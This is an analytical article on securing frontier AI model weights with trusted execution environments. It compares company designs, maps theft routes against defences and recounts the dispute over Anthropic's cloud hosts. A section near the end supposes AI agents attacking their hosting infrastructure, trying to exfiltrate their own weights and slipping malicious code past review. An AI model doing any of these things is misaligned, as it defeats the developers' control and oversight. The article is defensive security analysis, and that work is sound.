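Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. A small loader, which Anthropic calls a "virtual accelerator", runs in a separate virtual machine and looks like an accelerator to the rest of the server. The server sends the loader encrypted data and calls to execute. The loader decrypts the data, passes it to the real accelerator and returns encrypted results.

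Unlike a loader with a fixed set of functions, this one accepts new programs after it has started, as long as Anthropic's build server has signed them. The signature is supposed to show that several engineers have reviewed the code. This design lets engineers improve the inference code without changing the loader or its measurement. The KMS verifies that the loader accepts only signed programs, but it does not directly verify the program that will process the weights. Much of the security therefore depends on the build server and the review. An attacker who could get a malicious program signed would not need to break the TEE to reach the weights.

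The bigger difference is in the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design is built for an attacker who may control the host. Anthropic's own version leaves the host's hypervisor to isolate the loader and relies on the cloud provider to keep the hypervisor and the data centre secure. Anthropic's stated reason is that the features needed to share encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not yet well established. Its version can still disable debugging and obtain attestations, using a Trusted Platform Module that measures each stage of the machine's start-up. A key server checks the result before releasing any keys.

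This version would still make theft harder for an intruder who had taken over the ordinary part of the inference server, because the intruder could send requests to the loader but could not read its memory. The version gives much less protection against someone who controls the hypervisor. Anthropic said it would keep working on closing the gap and urged chip designers to build a root of trust into their accelerators, which would reduce how much software and hardware the developer has to trust.

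Anthropic also mentions possible additions. The loader could limit how fast data leaves it, or refuse to run a request without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses. Outside parties could check the trusted code and run independent key servers, so that Anthropic would no longer decide alone when to release a key.

### Designs that protect prompts

Several other companies have published similar designs, but most are meant to protect customers' data. *Security Model*, from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, describes one such design in detail. Cohere's service, Model Vault Encrypted, runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel's or AMD's hardware, together with an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode, and the link between the two is encrypted. The stated goal is that nobody involved in providing the service, including Cohere, can read the plaintext of a customer's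 prompts or responses.

Many parts are the same as in the design for weights. Cohere uses reproducible builds and publishes the source code of the images that run inside the TEE. A separate service from Intel checks the attestation. Some low-level firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform remains closed. Customers can confirm its version and that it is genuine, but they can't inspect it.

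In Cohere's system, the customer's software checks the attestation before it sends a prompt, whereas in a system that protects weights, the developer's KMS checks it before it releases a key. Cohere's system could still protect the customer's prompts even if the weights had arrived from a disk that the cloud provider can read. Encrypting the GPU's traffic and isolating its memory would, as a side effect, also make it harder to copy weights from a running machine, but Cohere does not list the weights among the things that Model Vault Encrypted protects.

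Google's Private AI Compute gives features on users' devices access to larger Gemini models in the cloud. According to Google's technical brief, CPU work runs in a TEE based on AMD hardware, while TPU work runs on a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". This is a weaker claim than saying that the TPUs have a TEE. *Private AI Compute* presents the design as a protection for personal information. Google trained the models, designed the TPUs and runs the data centres, so it has no cloud partner to hide the weights from.

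NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) confirms that Google hired the security consultancy to examine the system. NCC Group began by reviewing the architecture in spring 2025, then examined selected components in detail. This is more outside scrutiny than the OpenAI and Anthropic designs are publicly known to have had, but the goal NCC Group describes is the privacy of user data.

Apple's case is closer to that of a developer with a cloud partner. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that the company will run some of its AI features on Google Cloud, in collaboration with Google and Nvidia. The system had previously run only in Apple's own data centres. The change would put Apple's models on another company's machines, although Google is already somewhat familiar with them because Apple built them with the technology behind Gemini. Apple, too, describes the purpose as protecting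 users' privacy.

Hardware and software suppliers have published designs that cover weights. Nvidia describes an architecture in which an attestation service verifies the hardware before releasing "sensitive model decryption keys". Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar sequence for proprietary models, with one TEE on the CPU and another on the GPU. Both companies sell products for this kind of system, and their published designs are not evidence that frontier developers use them.

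| Design | What it sets out to protect | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Weights and prompts | Proposal |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025 | Weights, prompts or both | Reference design |
| Anthropic's virtual accelerator, 2025 | Weights and prompts | In development when announced |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and responses | Documented product |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users' data | In production |
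| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' data | In production |
| Nvidia and Red Hat | Weights and prompts | Suppliers' designs |

### What is in production

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed serving a frontier model from TEEs that receive the key to the weights only after attestation. The confirmed systems mostly protect users' data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in production. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are building them too, but this is a guess. Part of its evidence is a statement that OpenAI's long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device. That would keep conversations private, but OpenAI could do it without encrypting the weights.

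Anthropic has confirmed other protections for its weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights. The company also limits how much data can leave the environments that hold them, though it described these limits as preliminary.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed seven candidates for ambitious security research, including a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had not begun that study by early April, but it had begun building a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and developing a way to prove which weights had produced a given output.

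Anthropic (2026) reported in the October update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap that a prototype now runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic also signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare and harmless error. These measures could reveal that someone had altered or replaced a model, but they would not stop a thief from copying it.

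The mock-up led to plans for running inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic also added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own data centres and running more of its software directly on the hardware ("bare metal"), without a cloud provider's hypervisor. These changes could remove one of the parties that its 2025 design had to trust. The public roadmap does not mention a TEE for the weights, but Anthropic has removed some details to avoid informing attackers, and a working TEE could be one of them.

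## Which theft routes does it close, and which stay open?

A TEE protects the weights only on the machine running the model, and only while the model is running there, so a thief can often steal them from somewhere else. RAND sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories and warns that strong security in one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a thief can take a less protected copy of the weights if one exists.

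The table applies RAND's categories to the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with TEEs on both the CPU and the accelerator. "Closed" means the thief gets nothing usable without also succeeding by another route. "Narrowed" means the TEE stops some versions of the attack, and "open" means it makes little or no difference. The closed routes stay closed only if the chips work as intended.

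| RAND's category | Theft route | With a TEE | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Take over the host and read its memory | Closed | The host's software can reach only ciphertext |
| Running unauthorised code | Break in from a neighbouring virtual machine | Closed | Even control of the hypervisor does not open the TEE's memory |
| Running unauthorised code | Exploit a bug in the loader | Open | The thief's code runs inside the TEE, next to the plaintext weights |
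| Compromising credentials | Steal a host administrator's login | Closed | The administrator cannot read the TEE's memory |
| Compromising credentials | Steal a login that can edit the KMS policy | Open | The thief can give himself permission to decrypt |
| Undermining access control | Steal the encrypted weights and decrypt them later | Open | The TEE does not control a file that has already left |
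| Undermining access control | Forge an attestation with a chip's stolen signing key | Open | The KMS would send the data key to a fake TEE |
| Bypassing the security system | Copy the encrypted weights from storage, without the key | Closed | The thief has only ciphertext |
| Bypassing the security system | Start an outdated loader that the KMS still accepts | Open | The KMS releases the key to a program with a known flaw |
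| Bypassing the security system | Take a copy from a backup, training cluster or research system | Open | That copy is outside the TEE |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploit a bug in machine-learning software | Narrowed | A bug outside the TEE exposes no weights, but a bug inside it can |
| AI-specific attacks | Imitate the model through its outputs | Open | The thief does not need the weights |
| Access to data or networks | Tap the link between CPU and accelerator | Narrowed | Some chips encrypt this link and others do not |
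| Access to data or networks | Infer keys from timing or power use | Narrowed | The TEE turns off performance counters, but other signals remain |
| Physical access | Steal or probe the machine | Narrowed | Memory encryption stops simple copying, but some accelerators hold plaintext in their memory |
| Supply chain | Tamper with the loader's code or build | Open | The developer approves the altered program |
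| Supply chain | Tamper with the chips before delivery | Open | The TEE's guarantees all depend on the chips |
| Human intelligence | Bribe or coerce an insider | Narrowed | A host administrator has no plaintext to sell, but someone who approves code or controls keys can still let a thief in |

### An intruder on the inference host

Suppose an intruder controls the operating system, hypervisor, disks and network connection of a server that runs a frontier model.

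Without a TEE, the intruder in this example can take the weights. The server needs them in plaintext to run the model, so he can copy them from the CPU's memory on their way to the accelerator, or use the accelerator's driver to read them later. Even a raw copy of the accelerator's memory is useful, as *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains. Serving software such as PyTorch and vLLM loads the weights once, stores them in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. An attacker can work out from this regular layout where each layer begins and what shape it has. The intruder here has an easier job, because he can also read the software's own record of where it put everything.

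If the model runs across several servers, an attacker who can read the weights on one of them gets only the part stored there. That may still be serious. Many frontier models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each request activates only some of the sub-networks. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The attacker must still get that much data out of the building, which limits on outgoing traffic can make harder.

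With a TEE, the same intruder finds the encrypted weights, the encrypted data key and the loader, which contains no secrets. He can see when messages pass through the host and how large they are. He can also read customers' prompts if their encryption ends at the provider's server. But if he copies the TEE's memory, he gets ciphertext, and he can't attach a debugger. He can switch the server off, which interrupts the service but doesn't give him the weights.

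The attacker might next try to run a program of his own in place of the loader, but its measurement will be wrong and the KMS will refuse to send the data key. He could also start the real loader in debug mode, which lets engineers look inside a TEE during testing, so the KMS has to withhold the key in that case too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, they can probably be decrypted outside a TEE as well.

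The network is a more promising route for an attacker who controls the host, because all the loader's messages pass through the host. He can pose as a server the loader contacts, such as a DNS server. If the loader also fails to check certificates properly, he can pose as the KMS, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "a potentially devastating attack". In their design the real KMS encrypts the data key so that only the loader can read it, so intercepting the reply should not give him the key. The greater danger is probably that he sends a malformed reply that triggers a bug in the loader.

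If none of this works, an attacker who has broken into the host must also break into the KMS, the build server or a system with another copy of the weights.

### Storage and neighbours

Ordinary encryption stops a thief who copies the weights from storage without the key. RAND calls for encrypted weights and a KMS at SL2, and introduces confidential computing at SL4. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore let developers keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage, under weaker security than the TEE.

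A malicious neighbour is another customer whose virtual machine runs on the same physical server. Normally, a neighbour who breaks out of his virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor can read everyone else's memory. If the weights are in a TEE, he can read only ciphertext, like the intruder on the host.

Neighbours can also attack through the accelerator. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability that researchers revealed in January 2024, which let a malicious process extract private data from GPU memory, possibly including weights. A GPU that isolates the memory of a confidential workload should prevent this kind of theft, although a flaw in the isolation could allow it again.

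Jain and colleagues describe a third kind of neighbour, another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network, which may be able to reach the memory of the GPU that runs the model. In confidential mode, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs encrypt traffic to and from the CPU and other GPUs in the same protected group. The protection has to cover every machine that handles the weights, and Jain and colleagues warn that a single unprotected server or accelerator breaks that protection.

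Confidential mode controls access to the GPU's main memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. Another tenant on the same machine who can only attack through software still has to get past the access controls. Someone who can bypass the GPU's firmware or attach probes to its memory may be able to read the weights directly.

Jain and colleagues write that most AI inference runs without confidential computing because of the delay it adds, though they do not base this on a count of deployments. If they are right, an intruder can usually just copy the weights. They propose scrambling the arrangement of the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to interpret. This would not stop the intruder in the example, because it assumes that the host's operating system is trustworthy.

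### Getting inside the trusted program

The most direct way to defeat a TEE without breaking the hardware is to find a bug in the loader. The loader parses prompts, the files that contain the weights and architecture, and replies from the KMS. A bug in this parsing code could let an attacker run their own code inside the TEE, where the weights are in plaintext. An ordinary customer can try this only through prompts, while someone who controls the host can tamper with everything that reaches the loader.

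An attack like this could be hard to notice because the attestation would stay valid and engineers cannot easily watch a program running inside a TEE.

The risk grows with the amount of software inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the Linux kernel, the container software Docker, and the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow among the components whose flaws could endanger the TEE. Every unneeded network port also adds risk.

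RAND lists several flaws in this kind of software. Researchers found that attackers could run their own code through TorchServe, which serves PyTorch models, and through Hugging Face's Transformers library. OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypted connections, had 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in about nine years. None of these examples involved theft from a TEE, but a loader that includes the same software would have the same flaws.

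An attacker may also know about a flaw long before the developer does. RAND cites its own 2017 research on zero-days, vulnerabilities the software's vendor has not yet discovered. The median time between an exploit developer finding one and an outsider finding it was five years. An audit can reduce the number of bugs, but even if it finds none, someone may already know of a flaw it missed.

#### A compromised build

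Instead of the build server, an attacker could break into an engineer's workstation and insert malicious code before the developer approves the loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that malware can hide in the saved machine image used to create new build servers, so replacing a server may not remove it.

The malicious code can also arrive in third-party software. RAND describes how attackers replaced a component of PyTorch-nightly, an early-release version of PyTorch, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. In another case, discovered in 2024, an open-source maintainer unknowingly included a backdoor that affected a common Linux tool for remote login.

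A reproducible build would not catch a compromised package if every party downloaded the same one. RAND's SL4 requires software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for documenting how software was built. RAND cautions that SLSA does not show whether someone tampered with the source code, and that a program can meet the standard even if its dependencies don't. The developer therefore has to check both the loader's code and its dependencies.

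#### An outdated loader

Suppose the developer fixes a flaw in the loader and adds the new version to the KMS's approved list, but forgets to remove the old one. An attacker who controls a host can start the old loader in a real TEE. Its attestation is valid and its measurement is still on the list, so the KMS sends it the data key. The attacker then uses the flaw to take the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. It resembles the downgrade attacks that RAND describes, in which an attacker forces a system to use an older version of software that he knows how to break. RAND notes that vendors often keep supporting old versions, even ones they know are insecure, to avoid cutting off customers.

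A model developer has a similar reason to delay. Replacing the loader on a large fleet takes time, and once the KMS stops accepting the old version, a server that still has it cannot reload the model after a restart. Keeping both versions on the KMS's list avoids interruptions but leaves the theft route open until the replacement is complete. If the flaw is serious, removing the old version immediately is safer, even though some servers will stop working.

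### Copies outside the TEE

Weights may also be stored outside the inference server. RAND lists backups, researchers' local copies, checkpoints saved during training, and temporary copies that somebody forgot to delete. The security team may not know about all of these. RAND cites a case outside AI in which attackers took Uber's user data from database backups in a less secure environment.

Some plaintext copies of the weights are hard to eliminate because researchers use them. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights. An organisation could put every customer-facing copy in a TEE and still have plaintext weights on a research cluster.

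Jain and colleagues argue that weights are more exposed during inference than during training. Training usually takes place on a small number of closely managed clusters, and the weights keep changing. For inference, the developer copies the finished weights to many machines, often in other companies' data centres, where they stay in memory for long periods. This is a good reason to protect the inference servers first. But a thief who wants one copy will look for the least protected one, and a late training checkpoint may be almost as useful to him as the finished model.

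#### Stealing now and decrypting later

A thief can also take the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The thief might break into the KMS a year later, or someone might find a weakness in the encryption. More powerful conventional computers, or quantum computers, could make decryption practical.

Re-encrypting the weights with a new key does not protect the stolen file, which the old key can still decrypt. The developer can destroy the old key encryption key so that a later break-in at the KMS cannot unlock the stolen copy, but it must first be sure that it no longer needs any file encrypted under that key. Destroying the key does not protect the stolen copy if someone breaks the encryption itself.

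Quantum computers threaten common forms of public-key encryption more than the symmetric encryption normally used for large files. The KMS uses the loader's public key to send the data key through the host, so an intruder who recorded that exchange might eventually recover the data key with a quantum computer, unless the system used public-key encryption designed to resist such attacks.

The size of the weights creates a further problem because many encryption methods are safe only up to a certain amount of data per key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that terabytes of weights could exceed this limit sooner than ordinary files would. The risk increases if a developer uses the same key to encrypt several models or to encrypt one model repeatedly.

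A stolen model loses commercial value as better models appear, so a competitor may gain little from a copy that takes ten years to decrypt. A model that could help someone build a weapon would remain dangerous for longer.

### Imitating the model

In distillation, someone sends a model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. The new model imitates the original without containing its weights. A TEE can't prevent this, because the loader has to return answers. Distillation is less useful to an attacker than stealing the weights, because it requires another model and the computing power to train it, and the result may be worse than the original.

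In model extraction, an attacker goes further and tries to calculate the actual weights from the model's outputs. RAND cites researchers who recovered the embedding matrices, one component of a language model, from several OpenAI models through ordinary access. This does not show that an attacker could recover a whole frontier model. In 2024, opinions on extraction among RAND's experts ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible".

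The defences against imitation restrict how people use the model. RAND's SL3 includes limits on how fast each account can make requests and monitoring for suspicious patterns across accounts, because an imitator can open several. SL4 adds small random changes to the outputs. These measures make imitation slower or less accurate, but the answers must remain useful to paying customers.

Confidential computing can make distillation harder to detect. If customers encrypt their prompts so that only the TEE can read them, the developer cannot scan those prompts for signs of distillation unless the scanner also runs in a TEE. Putting the scanner in the same TEE as the loader would add another program that might have bugs.

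### AI agents as thieves

An AI agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as running commands on a computer. Agents have already gained unauthorised access in the Hugging Face breach. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on "AI self-attacks" as the fifth most cost-effective project in AI security. In these attacks, AI systems attack the infrastructure that hosts them.

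A TEE protects equally well against a human intruder and an agent that breaks into a host. But an agent may be better than a person at then finding bugs in the loader, because many copies of it could search the source code at the same time if that code is public. The developer can run the same search first, and has a strong reason to do so before approving each version.

The agent might also try to steal its own weights. Running on those weights does not let a model read them as a file. The loader performs the calculations and passes on the resulting text, and if the agent's commands run outside the TEE, they have no more access to the weights than any other program on the host. The agent might still reach the weights through its output. RAND notes that a model's output can cause a computer to run malicious code if the software that handles it does not check it properly. The loader should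 therefore check the model's output as carefully as a customer's prompt.

A TEE gives much less protection against an agent that is allowed to change the code inside it. If a developer uses agents to write and review the loader, an agent that got its own changes approved could add a function that sends out the weights. The TEE would then run the altered loader like any other approved program. In Anthropic's virtual accelerator design, the agent would only need to get a malicious program signed.

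RAND's rules for employees are a partial answer. At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours, for changes to the code that gives access to the weights, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Two copies of the same model would be a poor substitute for two human reviewers, because whatever led one to approve a malicious change would probably lead the other to approve it too.

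Permission rules for agents, another priority in Gekker and colleagues' survey, could let agents propose changes to the loader while only people approve the code, control the build server and update the list in the KMS. Reviewers would still have to understand the code well enough to spot a hidden function, which gets harder as agents write more of it.

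## Does it remove the need to trust a cloud partner?

Confidential computing removes some of the need to trust a cloud partner. It can shut out the cloud company's staff and anyone who breaks into its software. The developer still has to trust whoever built the isolation technology and whoever guards the machines, and in some clouds one company does both.

Frontier developers face this question with several companies at once. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, notes in a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that customers can use Claude in many regions of the Amazon and Google clouds and now through Microsoft too. He infers that copies of the weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to all three. A thief needs only one copy, so the model is only as secure as its least secure host. Putting the weights in TEEs at two clouds achieves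 little if a third runs them without a TEE. The hosts also use different chips, and a design built around Nvidia's GPUs doesn't carry over to Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models, so a host may also be a competitor. But it may have reasons not to steal a customer's weights. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* points out that Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a major provider of its inference. Stealing Claude would therefore put Amazon's investment at risk.

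### Four kinds of threat from a host

*Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between people who betray a cloud company and a company that breaks its own agreements. Four of the six authors work for Intel, which sells TEE hardware. The paper focuses mostly on providers that quietly alter a customer's model to save money or train on the customer's data. The distinction is equally useful for weight theft, but it needs a little more detail.

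Confidential computing works best against a rogue administrator who acts alone and against his employer's wishes, because his login gets him only ciphertext. Without a TEE, the developer depends on the provider's hiring, logging and access rules to stop him.

An intruder might instead take over the provider's control plane, the administrative system that starts, copies and reconfigures customers' machines. This gives him far more reach than one administrator has. But if he copies a protected virtual machine, the copied memory is still encrypted, and its key stays inside the original processor. He can also change security settings, so the developer has to keep the key to the weights where the control plane can't release it.

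The whole company might also take part in stealing the weights, on orders from its executives or a government. Its staff would then help with the theft, and its security team could alter the logs. The company could also sign and install new system software. Whether that software could read data inside the TEE depends on who built the TEE's isolation.

Finally, the provider has physical access to the machine. Its staff can open the case, attach instruments, swap components or move the server to a laboratory. Confidential computing protects least against this kind of access, because most of its guarantees are about software.

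### Who makes the isolation?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust and that the hardware measures programs correctly. On its cloud, AWS, Amazon can make that guarantee about a product it designed, the Nitro System, which underlies the virtual machines it rents out. Nitro consists of dedicated cards that control the server and its connections, a security chip that checks the system's firmware, and a small hypervisor that keeps customers apart. Customers can also create a Nitro Enclave, an isolated area that shares no memory or processor cores with the rest of their virtual machine. A program in the enclave gets its attestation document from Amazon's hypervisor.

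With AMD or Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, the chipmaker supplies the isolation and vouches for the signing key. The provider's hypervisor still runs the machine but is outside the protected area. To read the weights through software, the provider would need to find a flaw in the chip or in the program running inside the protected area, or get help from the chipmaker.

For this separation to work, someone other than the provider has to check the attestation, because a provider that checked its own machines could approve one without a TEE. Chrapek and colleagues note that a developer can use the provider's attestation service or an independent one, such as Intel's.

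The following table compares the two arrangements, assuming the loader has no exploitable bugs and the provider can't access the key service.

| Threat | Isolation made by the provider, as with AWS Nitro | Isolation made by AMD, Intel or Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue administrator | Stopped, if the provider built the system as it describes | Stopped, even if the provider's hypervisor has a back door |
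| Intruder in the control plane | Stopped, unless he can get altered isolation software signed and installed | Stopped, unless he also breaks the chip's protection |
| Company acting on orders | Little protection, because the company can change the isolation software | Reading the weights through software takes a flaw in the chip or its maker's help |
| Someone with the physical machine | Depends on the provider's hardware and its guards | Depends on the chip and the provider's guards |

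A separate chip maker therefore helps most when the cloud provider itself tries to steal the weights, but it also adds companies whose mistakes could expose them. A server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU depends on both manufacturers, while the provider still controls the building. The companies are also not wholly independent of each other. The three big cloud providers are among the chip makers' largest customers, and all of these companies are American, so one government could give orders to all of them.

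Amazon designs Trainium and Google designs the TPU, so on these accelerators the cloud provider is also the chip designer. Even a flawless TEE on either chip would leave the provider in control of the root of trust. A developer that runs one model on these chips and on an outside manufacturer's would keep the root of trust out of the cloud provider's control on only some of them.

### Amazon's claim, and what NCC Group checked

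Liguori, a vice-president at AWS, writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that Nitro prevents any person or service at AWS from accessing data while a customer's virtual machine is using it. He explains that a typical commercial hypervisor gives administrators full access to the system, whereas Nitro has no equivalent of the all-powerful "root" account. Operators maintaining a server must use a small set of commands, none of which can reach customer data. Amazon also includes this restriction in its service terms, so a customer would have a contract to enforce, but only after a breach.

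In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group to review the design. The consultants, Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of their report, examined seven claims:

1. No employee of the provider can log in to the underlying host.
2. No administrative command can access customer content on the host.
3. No employee can access customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted volumes.
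4. No employee can access encrypted data crossing the network.
5. Every use of the administrative commands requires authentication and authorisation.
6. The system logs every such use.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software that an authorised service has deployed.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven and found no gaps that would undermine them. Besides the missing login, they cite operator permissions that expire quickly and cover only particular machines, and quotas that limit how many machines one operator can affect. They also say that even someone with an operator's or a Nitro developer's access could not insert unauthorised functions into the system. They compare the potential damage from a malicious operator to that from a small hardware failure.

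This is useful evidence about rogue administrators, but the review was narrower than "affirmation" suggests. Redford and Kuan relied on interviews with Nitro's engineers, screen-sharing sessions and AWS documents. They did not test the system themselves or examine in depth how engineers had built particular components. They say they cannot confirm that the finished system matches its design. They also left out the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, and the physical security of the data centres.

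Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that outsiders find it hard to verify how a provider has implemented its restrictions on operators, then cite NCC Group's review as third-party verification. That gives the review too much credit, because NCC Group verified only that the restrictions make sense as a design.

The review is even weaker evidence about a company acting on orders. Redford and Kuan give no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS chooses them or is forced to make them. Their finding that nobody can insert *unauthorised* functions doesn't help, because AWS decides what to authorise. They also argue that Amazon's employees have no reason to want access to customer data and that such access would conflict with the company's business goals. This argument is persuasive for most customers, whose data is of no use to Amazon, but less so for a rival AI developer whose data includes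 its best model.

AWS (2026) reports that it has since introduced attestation for its ordinary virtual machines in 2025 and the Nitro Isolation Engine in 2026. The engine comes with a formal verification of the isolation between virtual machines, meaning a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The proof addresses some of what NCC Group left out, since it can rule out whole classes of bugs in the isolation software. But it can't stop AWS from replacing that software, and it doesn't protect against someone who physically probes the hardware.

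### The machine is in the provider's building

Pattern Labs and Anthropic include physical attacks among the basic risks of a TEE, such as a cold boot attack, in which a thief restarts a machine or chills its memory chips and reads the data left in them. Memory encryption defeats the simplest versions of this attack, but it doesn't cover the memory of Nvidia's GPUs.

Chip makers promise little protection against physical attacks, as RAND noted of Nvidia's GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also accept that a threat model may leave out some of the underlying hardware risks. Protection against these attacks therefore depends on the data centre's locks, guards and cameras. The cloud provider runs these, so the developer still relies on the provider, even though it adopted confidential computing to avoid doing so.

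A good reply to this objection is that a thief with instruments, whether a rogue technician or a burglar, must still reach the machine and then defeat the hardware. He therefore faces two defences where an ordinary cloud might have only one. Suppose, for illustration, that the guards stop nine in ten intruders and the hardware defeats nine in ten of those who get through. If the two defences are independent, one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

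The reply fails if the provider itself orders the theft, because its guards would let the attackers in. In the example, the chance of a successful theft rises to one in ten, and the hardware is the only protection left. This is still better than having no TEE, since one engineer with the right login might then be enough to steal the weights. To defeat the TEE, the provider would need specialists, equipment and time with the machine, and everyone involved could become a witness.

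Attestation does little to expose such an operation, because it identifies the chip and the code but not the building the chip is in. Encrypting the weights for particular chips, as OpenAI proposed, would not help if the provider moved one of those chips to its own laboratory. Habryka adds that a provider could alter its access logs. He doubts that Anthropic has its own cameras at its hosts or logs that the hosts cannot tamper with. Even with cameras, he argues, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that they were pointing at the right servers.

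### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

In late 2025, Habryka used this reasoning to argue that Anthropic was probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. His argument concerned the policy's ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic first applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Habryka had sent Anthropic an earlier version of the argument a month or two before, and he published it on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia.

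Under ASL-3, Anthropic committed to making its models "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that these must include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With a senior executive's support, such a team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude, and he thought a competent one could extract the weights without much difficulty. He concluded that a model's weights are "at most" as secure as the companies that host them.

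The weakest part of this argument is the evidence about the machines. Habryka inferred from public lists of regions that Claude runs in ordinary data centres, and he had no inside knowledge of what Anthropic had arranged with its hosts. His evidence for the data centres' weaknesses came largely from the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. He reasoned that Anthropic would not ask for protections its hosts already had. But the paper states that all three clouds already offer some of the guarantees it describes, and it doesn't assess any particular deployment of Claude.

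#### Anthropic's answers

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that the hosts could not extract the weights even with senior executives' support. Clinton answered briefly that a May update to the policy dealt with the concern.

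In that update, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from ASL-3, defining them as insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued that this put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He also doubted that the cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level.

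Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about the meaning of "insider". Habryka and the people he had consulted took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky thought it could cover anyone with authorised access, and cited a definition from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka estimated that if the word covered the hosts' staff, the threat model would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to the weights.

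Karnofsky explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process them. On that reading, a data centre manager who can reach the server but has no permission to use the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the policy should protect against him. Habryka concluded from this that Anthropic was in breach of the policy after all. Karnofsky guessed that such a manager would find it quite difficult to remove the weights, but said he was not confident.

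A commenter on the post defended the hosts, using AWS as the example. The commenter argued that Nitro keeps out even the most privileged staff, that NCC Group had confirmed this, and that standing next to a server is not the same as having access to its data. This is a good answer to the idea that an executive could get the weights just by walking up to a machine. Habryka conceded that point but replied that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could still extract them. NCC Group's review can't settle this disagreement because it excluded physical security. The review is also not evidence about Google or Microsoft, although the commenter offered AWS as typical of any competent provider.

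#### How likely is it?

Habryka did not expect such a theft. He guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told him that the chance that Microsoft had a team spying on its American customers was close to zero, because executives would risk prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller gain.

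Hodak is probably right that the law and the provider's reputation deter most such thefts today. But Anthropic's promise covered corporate espionage teams whether or not they were likely to try. Habryka complained that the company had promised more than it could deliver, though he did not call its choice of hosts especially reckless. He suggested that it make an explicit exception for the hosts, replace the word "insider", or define it.

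The exchange didn't establish whether a host could take Claude's weights. Anthropic's two representatives mainly argued that the company's promise did not cover this scenario. Neither publicly claimed that a TEE would stop a host whose executives had approved the theft, but Clinton said nothing about partnerships, so stronger protections could exist.

#### What has changed

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic replaced the whole policy with a third version in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the reaction, includes Habryka's view that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it. Changing what Anthropic promises about its hosts does not change what they are able to do.

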